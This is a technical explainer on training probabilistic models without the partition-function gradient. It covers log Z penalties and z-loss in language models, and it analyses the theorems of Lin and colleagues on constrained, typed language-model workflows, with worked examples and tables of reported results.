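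"Safe" here means that the correct answer gets the lowest energy, but the probabilities can still be wrong. Suppose one class is correct 80% of the time for some input and another 20%, and the squared distance between their centres is D. The energy loss puts the output a fifth of the way from the first centre to the second, where the energies are 0.04D and 0.64D. Turning these into probabilities gives the first class 65% if D = 1 and 92% if D = 4. Only D ≈ 2.3 gives the correct 80%, and nothing in the training makes D take that value.

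In *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) warns of the same problem in joint-embedding architectures, the modern relatives of the pair of networks above. For sequence models, a softmax plays the role of the V with fixed slopes, and it also protects constrained language models.

### A penalty on the logarithm of Z

A training method can add a penalty that grows as Z moves away from one, instead of relying on the architecture. The usual choice is (log Z)², which penalises a Z of 10 and a Z of 1/10 equally. A model trained this way is self-normalised, and its raw scores can stand in for probabilities when speed matters.

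The method comes from machine translation. In 2014, Jacob Devlin and colleagues wanted to use a neural language model inside a translation system that had to query it millions of times. The normaliser in question was that of a single word. For each context c, meaning the words so far, Z is the sum of the scores of all the words in the vocabulary that could come next. Their objective keeps log Z and adds the penalty, with a constant α that sets its strength:

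log s(w | c) − log Z − α(log Z)²

This saves time when the model is in use but not in training, which still has to compute Z for every context. In 2015, Jacob Andreas and Dan Klein proposed a cheaper objective that drops log Z and computes the penalty only on a random fraction γ of the contexts:

log s(w | c) − (α/γ)(log Z)² on the sampled contexts, and log s(w | c) on the rest

Dividing by γ makes up for the skipped contexts, so the average penalty is still α(log Z)². This is the shortcut with a restraint added. Since log s = log p + log Z, the two objectives are, on average:

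- Devlin and colleagues: log p − α(log Z)²
- Andreas and Klein: log p + log Z − α(log Z)²

In the second objective, log Z − α(log Z)² is largest at log Z = 1/(2α). If the model could shift all the scores in each context up or down independently, training could hold log Z at this value everywhere and maximise log p separately. Dropping log Z would then do no harm, and the result would be the maximum likelihood model with its scores multiplied by a constant.

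The penalty contributes −2α log Z × ∇ log Z to the gradient. It therefore restores −∇ log Z, the term that the shortcut left out, but with a weight of 2α log Z instead of one. The two match when log Z = 1/(2α). When log Z is above 1/(2α), the penalty pushes down the scores of competing words too strongly. When log Z is below zero, the weight is negative and the penalty raises those scores. A large α makes the weight more sensitive to small differences in log Z between contexts.

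For a model over whole strings, each evaluation of the penalty requires computing the partition function, which dropping its gradient was meant to avoid. Sampling a tenth of the contexts reduces the number of these computations tenfold, but each one is still as difficult.

### A comparison from 2018

Goldberger and Melamud (2018), in *Self-Normalization Properties of Language Modeling*, tested both objectives on a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was standard before transformers, with 650 units per layer. They used two datasets, the Penn Treebank (929,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000) and WikiText-2 (about two million training words and a vocabulary of about 33,000). They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. A model with a perplexity of 87 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 87 words. They normalised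 the scores exactly before measuring perplexity, so the figures reflect the quality of the distribution and not errors in Z.

| Training objective | Penn Treebank, best perplexity | WikiText-2, best perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, no penalty | 87.3 | 110.7 |
| Keeps log Z, adds the penalty | 85.0 | 109.1 |
| Drops log Z, penalty on a tenth of contexts | 117.5 | 201.5 |

These are validation results, using the best of three or four values of α for each penalised objective. Adding a mild penalty while keeping log Z did not raise perplexity. Dropping log Z raised it by about a third on the Penn Treebank and by about 80% on WikiText-2.

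The gap appears when the sampled penalty is the only thing limiting the scores, so sampling alone does not explain it. Goldberger and Melamud added the same sampled penalty to noise-contrastive estimation, which has its own way of keeping Z near one, and reached 87.1 on the Penn Treebank.

The Penn Treebank results also let us check the prediction that log Z settles near 1/(2α). The weight in the fourth column is 2α log Z, which should be one, and its spread is the standard deviation across contexts:

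| α | Predicted log Z | Measured mean log Z | Spread of the weight | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 6.14 | 0.11 | 117.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 119.4 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 1.6 | 143.7 |
| 100 | 0.005 | −0.02 | 6.0 | 209.5 |

The prediction is roughly right for the two weaker penalties. As α grows, the scores come closer to being normalised, but the weight varies more around its correct value and perplexity gets worse. The variation in the weight can't fully explain the high perplexity, because at α = 0.1 the weight is fairly steady and perplexity is still far above 87. Noise probably contributes, since nine contexts in ten push the scores up with no correction and the tenth gets a correction ten times as large. Goldberger and Melamud used only one sampling rate, so their results can't separate the effect of noise from other effects.

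On WikiText-2, the objective without log Z did not converge until the scores were capped by replacing each log score x with 10 tanh(x/5), which lies between −10 and 10. The perplexity was then 201.5 at α = 0.1, 1,481 at α = 1, and about 33,300 at α = 10 and α = 100. The last figure is roughly the vocabulary size, which is the perplexity of a model that gives every word the same probability.

The cap explains much of this collapse. If no log score can fall below −10, then with 33,278 words log Z can't fall below log 33,278 − 10, or about 0.413. The strong penalties set a target of 0.05 or less for log Z. The closest the model can get is to give every word the minimum log score, which makes all the words equally likely, and the measured log Z at α = 100 was 0.413. At α = 1, log Z was 1.02, so the minimum score alone spreads 54% of the probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The figure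 of 1,481 is therefore poor evidence about dropping log Z in general. The Penn Treebank comparison is cleaner, although needing a cap is a weakness of the objective.

### Why better models were harder to normalise

Goldberger and Melamud found that stronger models were further from self-normalised, although they had expected the opposite because the true probabilities sum to one. With the ordinary softmax on the Penn Treebank, increasing the model size from 30 to 650 units cut perplexity from 243 to 87 but raised the standard deviation of log Z from 0.97 to 2.31. With log Z kept and a penalty of α = 1, the standard deviation was much smaller but still doubled, from 0.09 to 0.18.

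Some of the variation was systematic. Log Z tended to be high where the model was confident, such as after "The United", where the next word was "States". In the 650-unit models trained with this penalty, the correlation between log Z and the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, was −0.45 on the Penn Treebank and −0.64 on WikiText-2. Larger models make more confident predictions, but Goldberger and Melamud thought this accounted for only part of the effect.

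Andreas, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015), in *On the accuracy of self-normalized log-linear models*, had already worked out why a mixture of confident and uncertain predictions is difficult. They study log-linear models, in which the log score is a weighted sum of features of the input and output. The last layer of a neural language model has this form. They ask how much likelihood a model loses if its log Z may vary by only about δ, and they prove that with plenty of data:

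lost likelihood ≤ (1 − δ/(R‖η‖)) × average KL divergence of the predictions from uniform

Here η is the maximum-likelihood weight vector, ‖η‖ is its length, and R is the largest length of a feature vector. The proof multiplies all the weights by δ/(R‖η‖). Every log score then lies between −δ and δ, so log Z is within δ of log K, where K is the number of possible outputs. Subtracting log K from every log score brings log Z within δ of zero. Because log Z is a convex function of the weights, shrinking them lowers the likelihood by no more than the bound allows.

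Normalising the model loses little if the predictions are close to uniform. A choice between two outputs with probabilities of 60% and 40% has a divergence from uniform of 0.02, so normalising loses at most 0.02 per prediction. At 99% and 1%, the divergence is 0.64 and the bound is almost useless.

Andreas and colleagues give a different bound for nearly certain predictions. The bound falls exponentially as δ grows, and it assumes binary input features and a single best output for every input. Shrinking the weights barely changes the best output's probability when its score is far ahead. If its log score leads by 10, its probability is 99.995%, and reducing the lead to 8 lowers it only to 99.97%.

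The hard cases combine both kinds of prediction. Andreas and colleagues give a small example with three inputs, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two outputs, −1 and 1. The log score is y(η₁x₁ + η₂x₂) + η₀, where y is the output. The normaliser is then:

log Z = log(2 cosh(η₁x₁ + η₂x₂)) + η₀

Log Z is the same for all three inputs only if η₁, η₂ and η₁ + η₂ have the same absolute value, which requires η₁ and η₂ to be zero. Andreas and colleagues state that no weights make log Z zero for all three inputs, but setting η₀ = −log 2 and the other weights to zero does so. The model then gives each output a probability of 1/2 whatever the input. With η₁ = η₂ = 1, the more likely output has a probability of 88% for the first two inputs and 98% for the third. Before adding η₀, log Z is 1.13 for the first two and 2.02 for the third, so no single constant can cancel both.

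This example depends on the model having only one constant to adjust. If the model could also add a multiple of x₁ and of x₂ to the log scores of both outputs, it could cancel log Z for all three inputs without changing any prediction. Andreas and colleagues prove that with more inputs, the variance of log Z can grow with the square of the size of the weights even in models with this freedom, whichever equivalent set of weights we choose. Their proof uses every combination of d yes-or-no features as an input, which gives 2^d normalisers to cancel with only d adjustments.

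That theorem concerns the variance of log Z, and Andreas and colleagues left open whether there is a matching lower bound on the lost likelihood. Their experiments on artificial data suggest that the loss is real. As they moved the predictions from uniform towards certain, the lost likelihood first rose and then fell. Ordinary text contains both predictable and unpredictable contexts, since "The United" almost determines the next word and "the" leaves thousands of possibilities.

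Imperfect normalisation may be good enough for some uses. Goldberger and Melamud tested their models on 1,040 sentences, each with a missing word and five candidates to fill it. Using raw scores instead of probabilities lowered the ordinary softmax model's accuracy by 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points, but changed the self-normalised models' accuracy by at most 1.1 points in either direction.

### Penalties on log Z in large language models

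Large language models now use the same penalty for a different purpose. Developers call it z-loss and add it to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct next token:

loss = −log p + λ(log Z)²

*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes z-loss as the most widely adopted remedy aimed specifically at output scores that grow out of control. As in the translation model, Z is the normaliser of a single token. Cross-entropy already contains log Z, so adding z-loss gives the same objective that Devlin and colleagues used, and it keeps the partition-function gradient.

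Penalties on the scores are meant to keep training numerically stable. Kim (2026) explains in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* that cross-entropy does not change when all the output scores for a token rise by the same amount, because the probabilities stay the same. The loss therefore does not stop the scores from drifting, and large numbers cause rounding errors in the low-precision arithmetic used to speed up training. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), diverging scores can lead to sudden jumps in the loss that training recovers from, or to slower divergence.

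Z-loss does change when all the scores shift by the same amount. Its gradient with respect to the log scores is 2λ log Z times the model's probabilities, so gradient descent on it lowers all the scores when log Z is positive. This effect is weak if λ is small. With λ = 0.0001 and log Z = 10, the z-loss gradient is 0.2% as large as the partition-function gradient already in cross-entropy.

Google trained its PaLM language model with z-loss on the output scores and reported that this made training more stable. Developers also use z-loss inside mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts. In these models, Z is a sum over the experts a token could go to, and the penalty keeps the scores for choosing among them small.

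*Output Embedding Centering* argues that z-loss treats a symptom rather than the cause. A language model computes each token's output score by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that token, called an output embedding. If the average of these vectors drifts away from zero, all the scores can shift together. The paper proposes subtracting the average from every output embedding after each training step, which removes this shared shift without changing the probabilities.

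Centring the log scores controls drift but does not make the model self-normalised. When the log scores average zero, Z is at least the vocabulary size, so log Z is at least 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The raw scores are therefore far from probabilities, but this does not matter if the softmax always divides by Z. Kim similarly penalises the distance of log Z from the logarithm of the vocabulary size rather than from zero.

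Kim tested several variants on GPT-2 and Pythia models. Perplexity stayed about the same with a small λ, but stronger penalties traded off perplexity against the size of the largest updates. Kim also found that similar z-loss values could accompany quite different parameter updates, because the effect depends on how the gradient propagates back from the output layer. For example, in models that use the same embedding table for input and output tokens, a penalty on the output scores also changes the input embeddings.

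## Language models with forbidden outputs: when the shortcut finds the right answer

The runaway growth described above cannot happen in a constrained language model, because its Z never exceeds one. That leaves open whether training on the raw score produces the maximum-likelihood model.

Lin and colleagues at Google studied this question for workflows of language models that they call Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades. Their paper appeared in 2025, and a revised version was published at ICLR in 2026. Its main theorem assumes that the best model is unique. This assumption fails for flexible models, but a small change to the theorem makes it unnecessary.

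### Workflows with typed steps

One of the workflows answers school mathematics questions, such as how much Tom pays in a year for four car washes a month at $15 each. A language model reads the question and writes a list of reasoning steps. A second model reads both and writes an arithmetic expression, here (15 × 4) × 12. An ordinary program then evaluates the expression and returns 720.

Each intermediate result has a required format, called its type. The expression, for example, must combine whole numbers using only the four basic operations. A parser checks every output, and a run of the workflow scores zero if any output fails. Otherwise its score is the product of the probabilities the models assigned to their outputs. The check can be any test a program can run. Lin and colleagues mention a type for coherent dialogue, where another language model judges whether a text qualifies.

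Z is the probability that a single run, with no second attempts, produces valid output at every step. For a question x, with r running over valid reasoning and e over valid expressions, it is:

Z(x) = Σ p(r | x) × [Σ p(e | x, r)]

The inner sum is at most one because p is an ordinary language model, and the outer sum is then at most one for the same reason. The program steps don't change this, provided each turns its input into exactly one string. The system guarantees that by writing each object as text in a single standard way. If a program step gave a score of one to both "720" and "720.0", Z could exceed one.

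Computing Z exactly is intractable even for simple rules. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love", which requires a sum over every text with that ending. Lin and colleagues drop the partition-function gradient because estimating it takes a lot of computation and the estimates have high variance.

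### The training loop

The training data contain questions and correct answers but no reasoning or expressions, so the loop has to supply them. It extends an earlier method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, in which a language model learns from its own reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer. In each pass over the data, the loop does the following for every question:

1. It runs the workflow. If an output fails to parse, it draws that output again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
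2. It keeps the run if the final answer is correct.
3. If the run failed or the answer was wrong, it runs a fallback workflow that reads both the question and the correct answer. This workflow uses the original language model without any of the training so far. The loop keeps the run if everything parses and it reaches the correct answer.
4. If both attempts fail, it skips the question until the next pass.

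The loop then updates the parameters along the gradient of the kept runs' log score. It scores a fallback run as if the workflow had been given only the question, so the models learn to produce the same steps without the answer.

This is an approximate form of expectation–maximisation, a standard method for models with hidden steps. The exact method would draw the hidden steps from the current model's distribution, given the question and the answer. Here, the fallback runs come from a different distribution, and the sampler keeps only the 40 most likely tokens at each position, then drops the least likely of those.

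The repeated attempts also change the distribution. Suppose the first model writes one of two pieces of reasoning with equal probability. After one piece, the second model always writes a valid expression, but after the other it does so only a quarter of the time. Z is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and dividing by Z gives the two pieces probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Redrawing only the failed expressions leaves both pieces at 0.5, as long as the attempts don't run out. Blocking tokens one at a time differs from normalising over whole strings in the same way, and the difference disappears as each step becomes reliable.

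A second version of the loop adds a helper, a trained workflow that proposes hidden steps from the question and the answer. To train it, the loop collects 32 runs from the helper and 16 from the fallback, and gives them importance weights based on their plausibility under the main workflow. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the second version raised accuracy on questions about financial reports from 36.0% to 41.7%, but barely changed it on school mathematics (82.2% to 82.4%). Both versions drop the partition-function gradient, so the quality of the sampled steps affects the results separately from that omission.

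### What the update maximises

Every kept run obeys the rule, so its score is the product of the models' probabilities. The rule therefore has no effect on the gradient of the log score and only determines which runs to keep. The update is ordinary fine-tuning on those runs, which raises the log-probability of each output given its input.

The log score is a sum with one term for each model in the workflow, so each model's gradient can be computed separately and in parallel. Keeping log Z would make each model's gradient depend on the other models. In the example with two pieces of reasoning, the first model's gradient would depend on how often the second model writes a valid expression after each piece.

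For a given question, the unnormalised likelihood of the correct answer is the probability that a run is valid throughout and ends in that answer. The normalised likelihood is the share of valid runs that end in it. If 80 of 100 runs are valid and 60 of those 80 are correct, the unnormalised likelihood is about 0.60, the normalised likelihood about 0.75, and Z about 0.80.

The shortcut counts a formatting failure as a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues point out that their loop resembles REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The average reward of a single run equals the unnormalised likelihood, which may be the more useful quantity to maximise for someone who can't repeat failed runs.

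The two likelihoods can rank models differently. Suppose another model produces 95 valid runs out of 100, and 63 of those 95 are correct. Its unnormalised likelihood is higher, at 0.63 against 0.60, but its normalised likelihood is lower, at 0.66 against 0.75. The theorem gives conditions under which a model that maximises the unnormalised likelihood also maximises the normalised one.

### Theorem 1

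Write θ for a setting of all the parameters, s(θ) for the unnormalised likelihood of the data and p(θ) = s(θ)/Z(θ) for the normalised likelihood. Theorem 1 has three premises:

- Z(θ) is at most one for every θ.
- One setting, θ*, has a higher normalised likelihood than every other setting.
- θ* is fully compliant, so Z(θ*) = 1.

The conclusion is that θ* is also the only setting that maximises the unnormalised likelihood. For any other setting θ:

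s(θ*) = p(θ*) > p(θ) ≥ s(θ)

The equality holds because Z(θ*) is one. The strict inequality is the second premise. The last step holds because dividing s(θ) by a number that is at most one cannot make it smaller.

Lin and colleagues state the theorem for complete runs, including the reasoning and the expression, but the data contain only the answers. The argument still works for answers alone, because the unnormalised likelihood of an answer is the total score of all valid runs that end in it, and dividing this by the same Z gives its normalised likelihood.

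The theorem compares maxima but does not guarantee that training reaches one. Sampling approximations in the training loop can prevent that, as can the usual difficulties of optimising a neural network.

### Full compliance is not well-specification

The first premise holds by construction for any constrained language model. The third is harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues call a fully compliant setting "well-specified", which means something different in statistics.

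A setting is fully compliant if it never breaks the rule, and a family is well-specified if it contains a setting that reproduces the true distribution. Neither property implies the other. Model A reproduces the data at q = 1/2, where its valid mass is only 3/4, but it is fully compliant only at q = 0, where it produces only aa.

Theorem 1 requires the best available model to be fully compliant, but that model may still be wrong. Suppose we fix u, Model B's probability of b after an a, at 1/4. No setting can then give aa and ab equal probability, so the family is not well-specified for our data. Its best fit gives the three strings probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. This fit has r = 1/3 and v = 0, where Z = 1, and training on the raw score leads to the same setting. The shortcut therefore makes the same error as maximum likelihood.

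Lin and colleagues' definition of compliance is also stricter than the proof requires. Under the definition, every model in the workflow must give valid output for every valid input it could receive, including questions that are not in the data, whereas the proof uses only the value of Z on the training questions.

### Why the best model is rarely unique

A flexible model can lower the scores of all valid strings by the same factor and give the freed probability to invalid strings. Dividing by Z cancels the factor, so the normalised likelihood stays the same. If one of the best models never produces invalid strings, a flexible family will usually contain others that fit equally well but often produce them.

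Model B has a whole curve of such models. It reproduces the data after division by Z whenever u = 1/2 and r = 1/(3 − 2v), for any v from zero up to but not including one:

| P(b after b), v | P(first = b), r | Z | Score of each data string | Probability after dividing by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 9/10 | 5/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

In the second row, all three letter probabilities are 1/2, so each of the four strings has probability 1/4 before the rule removes bb. The fit is perfect even though the underlying model produces bb a quarter of the time. The second premise of Theorem 1 is therefore false for Model B, so the theorem as stated does not apply.

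Moving probability from one invalid string to another changes neither the normalised likelihood nor Z. For example, above 3/4, a model of longer strings could break the rule in many different ways with the same valid mass.

Lin and colleagues use LoRA, a technique that trains small additions to the language model's weight matrices. In their version, each addition is the product of a column and a row of numbers. Doubling the column and halving the row gives exactly the same model, which is another, more mundane reason why no parameter setting can be the only best one.

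### A version without uniqueness

The theorem needs only a small repair. Let L(θ) be the normalised log-likelihood summed over the training examples, and let R(θ) be the corresponding sum of raw log scores. With xᵢ for the input of example i:

R(θ) = L(θ) + Σ log Z(xᵢ; θ)

If at least one setting θ* maximises L and has Z = 1 on every training input, then the settings that maximise R are exactly those that meet both conditions.

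The proof uses the same chain, with ≥ in place of the strict inequality:

R(θ*) = L(θ*) ≥ L(θ) ≥ R(θ)

So no setting has a higher R than θ*. Another setting θ also maximises R if and only if both inequalities are equalities. The first is an equality when θ also maximises L. The second is an equality when the log Z terms sum to zero, which means each term is zero because none can be positive.

This version allows any number of best models and requires compliance only on the training inputs. Among models that fit equally well, the raw score selects those that never break the rule on those inputs, whereas the normalised likelihood ranks them all equally. Neither version guarantees compliance on new inputs.

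### Fitting Model B by hand

Model B meets the condition, because the first row of the table fits the data perfectly with Z = 1. The raw score should therefore lead there. Averaged over aa, ab and ba, the log score is:

(2/3) log(1 − r) + (1/3) log r + (1/3) log(1 − u) + (1/3) log u + (1/3) log(1 − v)

Each parameter appears in its own terms, so we can maximise over each one separately. The slope with respect to r is 1/(3r) − 2/(3(1 − r)), which is zero at r = 1/3. The terms in u are symmetric and peak at u = 1/2. The slope with respect to v is −1/(3(1 − v)), which is always negative, so the maximum is at v = 0.

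These values are just frequencies in the data. One string in three starts with b, half of those that start with a continue with b, and none has a b after a b. The resulting scores are:

- aa: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3
- ab: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3
- ba: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3
- bb: 1/3 × 0 = 0, with or without the rule

The model reproduces the data exactly with Z = 1. The same is true for any other shares of aa, ab and ba, since Model B can match them all with v = 0. In general, the condition holds if the underlying language model can reproduce the data without the rule, because data that obey the rule contain no invalid strings.

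When training starts at r = u = v = 1/2, the model already fits the data after division by Z, so the full gradient is zero and maximum likelihood training leaves the parameters unchanged. The raw score has a slope of −2/3 with respect to both r and v, so training on it moves the model towards full compliance. The two fitted models define the same distribution over valid strings, but generating a valid string by rejection takes 4/3 draws on average from the maximum likelihood model and exactly one from the other. In this case, leaving out the partition-function gradient improves the model without worsening its fit.

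### When compliance is only nearly complete

A real language model cannot reach v = 0. A softmax with finite scores gives every token a positive probability, so if the rule forbids any possible output, Z stays below one. Taken literally, neither the third premise of Theorem 1 nor the condition in the repaired version ever holds for such a model.

A parameter setting only needs to come close to the best likelihood, with Z close to 1. Suppose some setting θ₀ has an average normalised log-likelihood within a of the best possible value, and −log Z averages b over the training inputs. Its average raw log score is then within a + b of that best value. The normalised log-likelihood is never below the raw log score, so any setting that scores at least as high as θ₀ on the raw objective has a normalised log-likelihood within a + b of the best, and its average −log Z is at most a + b.

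With r = 1/3, u = 1/2 and v = 0.01, Model B has a valid mass of 0.9967, and its average log score is about 0.00335 below the upper limit of log(1/3). Almost all of this gap is log Z, since the normalised log-likelihood is only about 0.00001 below its best value.

The guarantee is weak if the family contains no model that both fits well and rarely breaks the rule. The shortcut may then produce a model that fits less well but breaks the rule less often, as it does for Model A, whose best fit has a valid mass of only 3/4. In a September 2025 version of their paper, Lin and colleagues warned that their justification might not hold for harder problems or if the trainable additions had less capacity. They suggested estimating or bounding the partition-function gradient as future work. The conference version leaves out this discussion.

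With few training examples, the condition is easier to meet, but meeting it is less informative. Suppose each question appears once, with one correct answer. A workflow that always gave the correct answers would have an unnormalised likelihood of one, the highest possible value. Its Z would also be one on those questions, because every run that reaches a correct answer is valid. A model with enough capacity to memorise the training set therefore comes close to satisfying the condition, whatever the rule.

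Models are usually trained to do well on new examples, not to memorise the training set. Lin and colleagues train on 100 examples and stop when accuracy on separate validation examples has not improved for four passes. A model saved this way may be far from either maximum, so its quality depends on the path training took. Their second theorem addresses this by bounding the bias of each update in terms of the valid mass.

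### Results on reasoning tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the system on several sets of questions, using Google's Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. MGSM contains school mathematics problems in several languages, and the researchers trained and tested separately in nine of those languages. MGSM-SymPy uses the same problems but requires the answer to be an arithmetic expression. FinQA contains questions about financial reports, and MuSR contains puzzles in story form, such as murder mysteries.

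Each task had 100 training and 30 validation examples. The test sets had 120 problems per language for the two mathematics tasks, 300 for FinQA, and 120 or 126 for the MuSR tasks. The main baseline was DSPy, a framework that improves a workflow by searching for better prompts without changing the model's weights. For MGSM, the comparison also included the original STaR method, which does not use types.

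| Task | Model | DSPy, best result | Untyped STaR | Typed workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Gemma 7B | 1.6% | 10.5% | 27.3% |
| MGSM | Gemma 2 27B | 81.9% | 76.9% | 82.2% |
| MGSM-SymPy | Gemma 2 27B | 57.1% | – | 75.9% |
| FinQA | Gemma 7B | 0.7% | – | 9.7% |
| FinQA | Gemma 2 27B | 12.7% | – | 34.0% |
| FinQA | Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | – | 24.7% |
| MuSR | Gemma 7B | 36.5% | – | 62.6% |
| MuSR | Gemma 2 27B | 51.5% | – | 65.0% |
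| MuSR | Qwen 3 8B | 61.5% | – | 63.7% |

The typed workflow had the highest accuracy in every row, though its lead on MGSM with the 27B model is about three of 1,080 test problems. Other tables in the paper give 36.0% instead of 34.0% for FinQA with the 27B model.

These comparisons are between whole systems, and the source of the gain varies by task. On FinQA with the 27B model, the typed workflow scored 13.0% before training, about the same as DSPy, so training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Training also accounts for the gain on MGSM with Gemma 7B, where the untrained workflow scored 0.5%. On MGSM-SymPy, the untrained workflow already reached 69.5%, so about two-thirds of the trained workflow's lead over DSPy came from the prompts, the structure of the workflow and the way it chose answers.

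On MuSR with the 27B model, the trained workflow's lead over DSPy came from how the answer was chosen. When the workflow generated answers directly, it scored 51.6%, almost the same as DSPy. The 65.0% in the table comes from estimating each possible answer's unnormalised probability from 32 samples and dividing by the total over all the answers. This brings back a normaliser at inference, but one with only a few terms.

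For the other tasks, the workflow also draws 32 runs per question and chooses the answer whose runs have the highest total score. Z is the same for every answer to a given question, so leaving it out cannot change which answer is chosen. Extra computation did not let DSPy catch up with the typed workflow on FinQA. DSPy never exceeded 14.3%, even with up to 33 million tokens for its prompt search and votes over as many as 500 samples. Training the typed workflow used 27 million tokens.

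Untyped STaR has no rule, so its Z is one and there is no partition-function gradient to drop. It seems the closest control because it also trains on reasoning that led to correct answers, but it differs from the typed system in its prompts and in how it divides the work between models. With Gemma 7B, untyped STaR scored 22.5% in Chinese against 24.2% for the typed workflow, and 0% in Russian against 31.7%. With the 27B model, it scored slightly higher than the typed workflow in Russian and Telugu.

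None of the reported runs kept the partition-function gradient, so the results show that a system trained without it can work well, but not whether including it would have helped or hurt. A direct test would change only the update and keep the same workflow, training runs and method of choosing answers. It would need extra samples to estimate the missing term, because the loop's own runs involve repeated attempts and exclude unlikely tokens. Lin and colleagues had already drawn suitable samples to measure valid mass, running the model 100 times per validation question without repeating attempts or excluding unlikely tokens.

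## How large the bias is while training is under way

Theorem 1 compares finished models. In a second theorem, Lin and colleagues bound how far each training update can depart from the maximum likelihood update. The bound is 2G(1 − Z), where Z is the valid mass for the input and G is an upper bound on the size of every component of the gradient of a run's log-probability. A run includes every reasoning step as well as the final answer.

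### Where the bound comes from

The underlying language model assigns output y the probability m(y). Applying the rule and dividing by Z gives the probability p(y), which is m(y)/Z if y is valid and 0 if it is invalid.

The partition-function gradient is the average gradient of the log score under p. The score of a valid output is m(y), so:

∇ log Z = Σ p(y) ∇ log m(y)

The same average under m is zero, because m(y) ∇ log m(y) equals ∇m(y) and the probabilities m(y) always sum to one:

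Σ m(y) ∇ log m(y) = Σ ∇m(y) = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

∇ log Z = Σ (p(y) − m(y)) ∇ log m(y)

No component of ∇ log m(y) is larger than G, so no component of ∇ log Z is larger than G times the sum of |p(y) − m(y)|. Applying the rule and dividing by Z raises the total probability of the valid outputs from Z to one and lowers that of the invalid outputs from 1 − Z to zero. Each change adds 1 − Z to the sum, so no component of ∇ log Z is larger than 2G(1 − Z).

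Half of that sum is the total variation distance between p and m, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outputs. Here the distance is 1 − Z, which is the difference between their probabilities for the set of invalid outputs.

This distance reflects a difference in which outputs training lowers. Maximum likelihood lowers competing outputs in proportion to p, so it lowers only valid ones. The shortcut lowers them through the softmax, in proportion to m, so invalid outputs receive a share 1 − Z of the reduction. For Model A at q = 1/2, maximum likelihood gives aa, ab and ba a weight of 1/3 each, while the shortcut gives all four strings a weight of 1/4.

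### The exact size of the omitted term

Let V be the average of ∇ log m(y) over the model's valid outputs and I the average over its invalid ones. V is equal to ∇ log Z, by the first equation above. The average over all outputs is zero, so ZV + (1 − Z)I = 0. Subtracting this zero from V gives:

∇ log Z = (1 − Z) × (V − I)

No component of V or I is larger than G in absolute value, so no component of their difference is larger than 2G, which gives Theorem 2 again. Solving the zero-average equation for V gives ∇ log Z = −I(1 − Z)/Z and a second bound, G(1 − Z)/Z. The second bound is tighter whenever Z is above one half, and close to full compliance it is about half as large as the first.

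To check this on Model A, we can use the log-odds of q, log(q/(1 − q)), as the parameter. A softmax works with quantities of this kind, and they keep G finite. If q itself were the parameter, the gradient for bb would be 2/q, which has no upper limit as q approaches zero. With log-odds, a string containing n b's has the gradient n − 2q:

| | q = 1/2 | q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid mass Z | 3/4 | 8/9 |
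| Average gradient on valid strings, V | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| Gradient on bb, I | 1 | 4/3 |
| (1 − Z)(V − I) | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| Largest gradient of any string, G | 1 | 4/3 |
| Theorem 2, 2G(1 − Z) | 1/2 | 8/27 |
| Tighter bound, G(1 − Z)/Z | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The omitted gradient is negative because a smaller q makes bb less likely. The tighter bound is exact here because bb is the only invalid string and no other string has a larger gradient.

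### What the bound leaves open

The bound is useful only when Z is close to one. The components of ∇ log Z can't exceed G, because it is an average of gradients whose components never exceed G. When the valid mass is one half or less, the bound in Theorem 2 is at least G, so it adds nothing. Under some rules, a model's valid mass is far below one half. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that fewer than 1% of 500 samples were valid on each of its grammar benchmarks, where the bound would be about 2G.

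Lin and colleagues give no value for G, which can grow with the length of the output. The log-probability of a run is a sum over its tokens, so if each token contributes at most g to any component of the gradient, a run of 500 tokens can have G = 500g. Even with Z = 0.995, the bound is then 5g. That is only 1% of the largest gradient a run could have, but typical gradients may be much smaller.

The theorem also bounds the absolute size of the omitted term, but the term's effect depends on its size relative to the rest of the update. Near the maximum of the normalised likelihood, the full gradient approaches zero, so even a small ∇ log Z can make up most of the update.

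A given bias moves the parameters further when the likelihood is flatter. Suppose the normalised log-likelihood falls by cd²/2 at a distance d from its maximum, and the bias is a constant slope of 0.01. Training on the raw score stops at d = 0.01/c. With c = 1, the parameters shift by 0.01, which lowers the log-likelihood by 0.00005. With c = 0.001, they shift by 10, which lowers it by 0.05.

The limit from the previous section still applies at the end of training. Maximising the raw score lowers the normalised log-likelihood by at most −log Z, where Z is measured at the maximum likelihood solution. In the example with c = 0.001, the slope of 0.01 over the distance of 10 raises log Z by 0.1. This is possible only if Z was about 0.90 or lower at the start.

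### A push towards valid outputs

The shortcut's update is the maximum likelihood update plus ∇ log Z, which points towards greater valid mass. Researchers in neuro-symbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logical rules, add a similar term on purpose. They call −log Z the semantic loss.

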